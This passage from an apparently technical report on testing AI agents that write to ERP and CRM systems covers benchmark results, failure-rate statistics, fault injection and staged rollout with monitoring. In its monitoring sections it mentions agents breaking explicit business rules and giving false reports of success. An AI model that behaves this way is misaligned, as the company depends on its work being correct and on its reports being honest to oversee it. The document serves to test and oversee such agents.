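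Rana and Ivanov's ERP-Bench runs 300 purchasing and manufacturing tasks in Odoo 19, a widely used open-source ERP system, with a fresh database for each task. Ten ERP practitioners helped design the workflows. A mathematical solver calculates the best possible plan for each task, and the grader accepts any final state that obeys the rules and matches that plan's quality. Agents obeyed every rule in 25.9% of 15,000 runs and found a best plan in 17.4%. When they obeyed the rules, their plans were usually close to the best, so their main weakness was breaking explicit rules such as delivery deadlines or supplier limits.

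These averages include weak models and awkward interfaces. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 60.7% of the tasks at least once in five tries through Odoo's API and 44.3% through a browser, which cost about 14 times as much. A test result therefore applies only to the connector it used.

CRM-Agent-Bench has 555 tasks in nine areas of customer service and sales. Sixteen systems passed between 64.3% and 83.6% of them in the first round. The benchmark covers refusals by the back-end system well. In one task, the agent must not move money out of a frozen account and has to explain why. On the tasks with such prohibitions, agents avoided every forbidden action in 91.2% of runs but met all the requirements in only 66.8%, so most failures were incomplete or incorrect work rather than violations. However, only 200 of the 555 tasks check the records, so a double charge like the one above could go unnoticed in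 many of the others.

| Benchmark | Faults covered | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Thinkingbox | Refusals and failed lookups | Lost replies, outages, and the truth of most final reports |
| ReliabilityBench | Timeouts, rate limits, partial or outdated replies, changed formats | Writes that take effect behind a timeout |
| ERP-Bench | None injected; the difficulty is in the business rules | Lost replies, outages, handing over to a person, and the final report |
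| CRM-Agent-Bench | Refusals by the back-end system | Lost replies and outages; it excludes infrastructure failures from the score |
| Limbo | Lost replies, delayed requests, double delivery, outages | A real ERP system or mainframe |

These benchmarks can help a company choose a model, but the choice also depends on the type of work. In Thinkingbox, Claude Opus 5 passed 81% of retail runs but only 50% of hotel-booking runs.

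### Setting an acceptance limit

A perfect test result does not prove that an agent never fails. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of *n* independent runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time satisfies

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is about −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. With no failures in 300 runs, a company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. With 20 clean runs, as in the best Thinkingbox results, the true rate could still be as high as about 14%. One failure raises the limit to about 4.7/*n*.

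The formula requires independent runs, and repeats of the same case are far from independent. Li corrects for this by replacing *n* with

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*),

where *m* is the average number of runs per group of related cases and *ρ* measures how similar the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). When he ran the same situations twice, the two runs agreed on whether there was a duplicate in 96% of cases, which corresponds to a *ρ* of about 0.9 for exact repeats. Suppose a company tests 20 invoices 50 times each and sees no failures. The 1,000 runs are then worth about

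1,000 / (1 + 49 × 0.9) ≈ 22

independent ones, and the failure rate could be 14% instead of 0.3%. A few repeats are necessary to find unpredictable behaviour, but after that the effort should go into new invoices, suppliers and faults.

To decide what rate is acceptable, the company can start from the harm. The number of duplicates to expect is

writes × share with an ambiguous outcome × duplicate rate after such an outcome.

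Suppose an agent makes 10,000 writes a year and 0.2% of them have an ambiguous outcome. With the duplicate rates that Li measured without and with keys on every write, this gives

- 10,000 × 0.2% × 28% = 5.6 duplicates a year
- 10,000 × 0.2% × 4% = 0.8 duplicates a year.

All three rates are illustrative. The 0.2% is an assumption, and the 28% and 4% depend on the mix of faults in Limbo, which Li deliberately made difficult. If duplicates occur independently, even an expected 0.8 a year means a 55% chance of at least one in that year.

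A company can also start from the duplicate rate it will accept and calculate how many test runs it needs. If it will accept one duplicate in 10,000 writes, and 20 of those writes have ambiguous outcomes, then fewer than 5% of ambiguous outcomes may lead to a duplicate. Showing this takes about 60 independent runs with an injected fault, none of which produces a duplicate. Without fault injection, the company would need about 30,000 ordinary postings to get 60 ambiguous outcomes.

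Each type of fault should be tested in its own 60 runs. Limbo showed that an agent can handle lost replies well and delayed requests badly, and a mixed test would hide the weakness if it included few delayed requests.

Each score needs its own limit. An accounts department might accept failures that the agent reports on 10% of invoices, since a clerk can finish those, but allow no unintended changes to other records during the test.

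### How far simulated faults resemble real ones

ERP-Bench uses a real ERP system without faults. Limbo includes faults but doesn't use a real ERP system, and none of the five benchmarks includes a mainframe. These benchmarks can't show how an agent would respond when CICS commits an invoice without the coordinator's decision, when code -913 leaves half a posting pending, or when a batch job fails six hours after the agent's session has ended.

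Simulated faults are also simpler than real outages. A typical test breaks one call in an otherwise healthy system. In a real outage, many writes become ambiguous at about the same time, searches slow down, and the accountant who should take over is dealing with 50 other cases. An average of 20 ambiguous writes a year could mean that all 20 happen in one afternoon. The mix of faults in a test also limits what it can show, as in the MCP fault study.

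A company can get closer to reality in its own test installation, where the real connector talks to the real software:

- Cut the network connection just after the ERP system commits.
- Stop the process that carries out background updates, so that a document number comes back for a posting that never reaches the ledger.
- Run two programs that lock each other's records, to produce a genuine deadlock code.
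- Replay error replies from the company's own logs, and reconstruct its past incidents.
- Break many calls at once, with a backlog and no person available to answer.

Delays used in the test should come from the live system's logs, because a test installation with little traffic will usually respond faster. Even with realistic delays, the test covers only faults that somebody has thought of.

### From read-only access to limited writes

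Live use should therefore begin with little authority and expand in stages:

| Stage | What the agent may do | What the company can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Test copy | Everything | How the agent handles chosen faults |
| Live, read-only | Read records and propose postings that the harness doesn't send | Whether its proposals match what clerks actually post |
| Live, with approval | Post an invoice after a clerk approves it | How the connector behaves, and how long real postings take |
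| Live, limited | Post up to 20 invoices a day below 500 euros, with payment blocked until a check the next morning | How often outcomes are ambiguous, and how the agent deals with them |
| Live, wider | Post larger amounts, for more suppliers | Whether the rates hold as the work changes |

The read-only stage is good at finding wrong amounts and suppliers, but it can't produce a duplicate because the agent sends nothing. The limited stage can, but if 0.2% of writes have ambiguous outcomes, an agent making 20 writes a day meets one only every 25 days on average. A month without duplicates is therefore almost no evidence that the agent avoids them. The company should base the next step on how many ambiguous outcomes the agent has handled correctly and on the fault injection results, rather than on how much time has passed.

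Once the agent is live, monitoring has to replace the figures assumed in the test with measured ones. The harness can measure the share of writes with ambiguous outcomes and how long each change takes to become visible. If that share is 1% instead of 0.2%, the expected duplicates in the example rise from 5.6 to 28 without keys, and from 0.8 to 4 with them. A nightly comparison should cover the whole ledger as well as the entries in the action ledger, because a duplicate or collateral change may be missing from the agent's own records. Staff should also check a random sample of the agent's reports against the records, including reports that nobody has questioned.

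After any confirmed duplicate, collateral change or false report of success, the company should return the agent to read-only access until somebody has found the cause, and add the incident to the test cases. It should repeat the full test after a change to the model, its reasoning setting, the instructions, the connector or the ERP system's configuration. It should also hide some cases from the people who adjust the agent, because they could otherwise refine the instructions until the agent passes the familiar cases but still fails on new ones.
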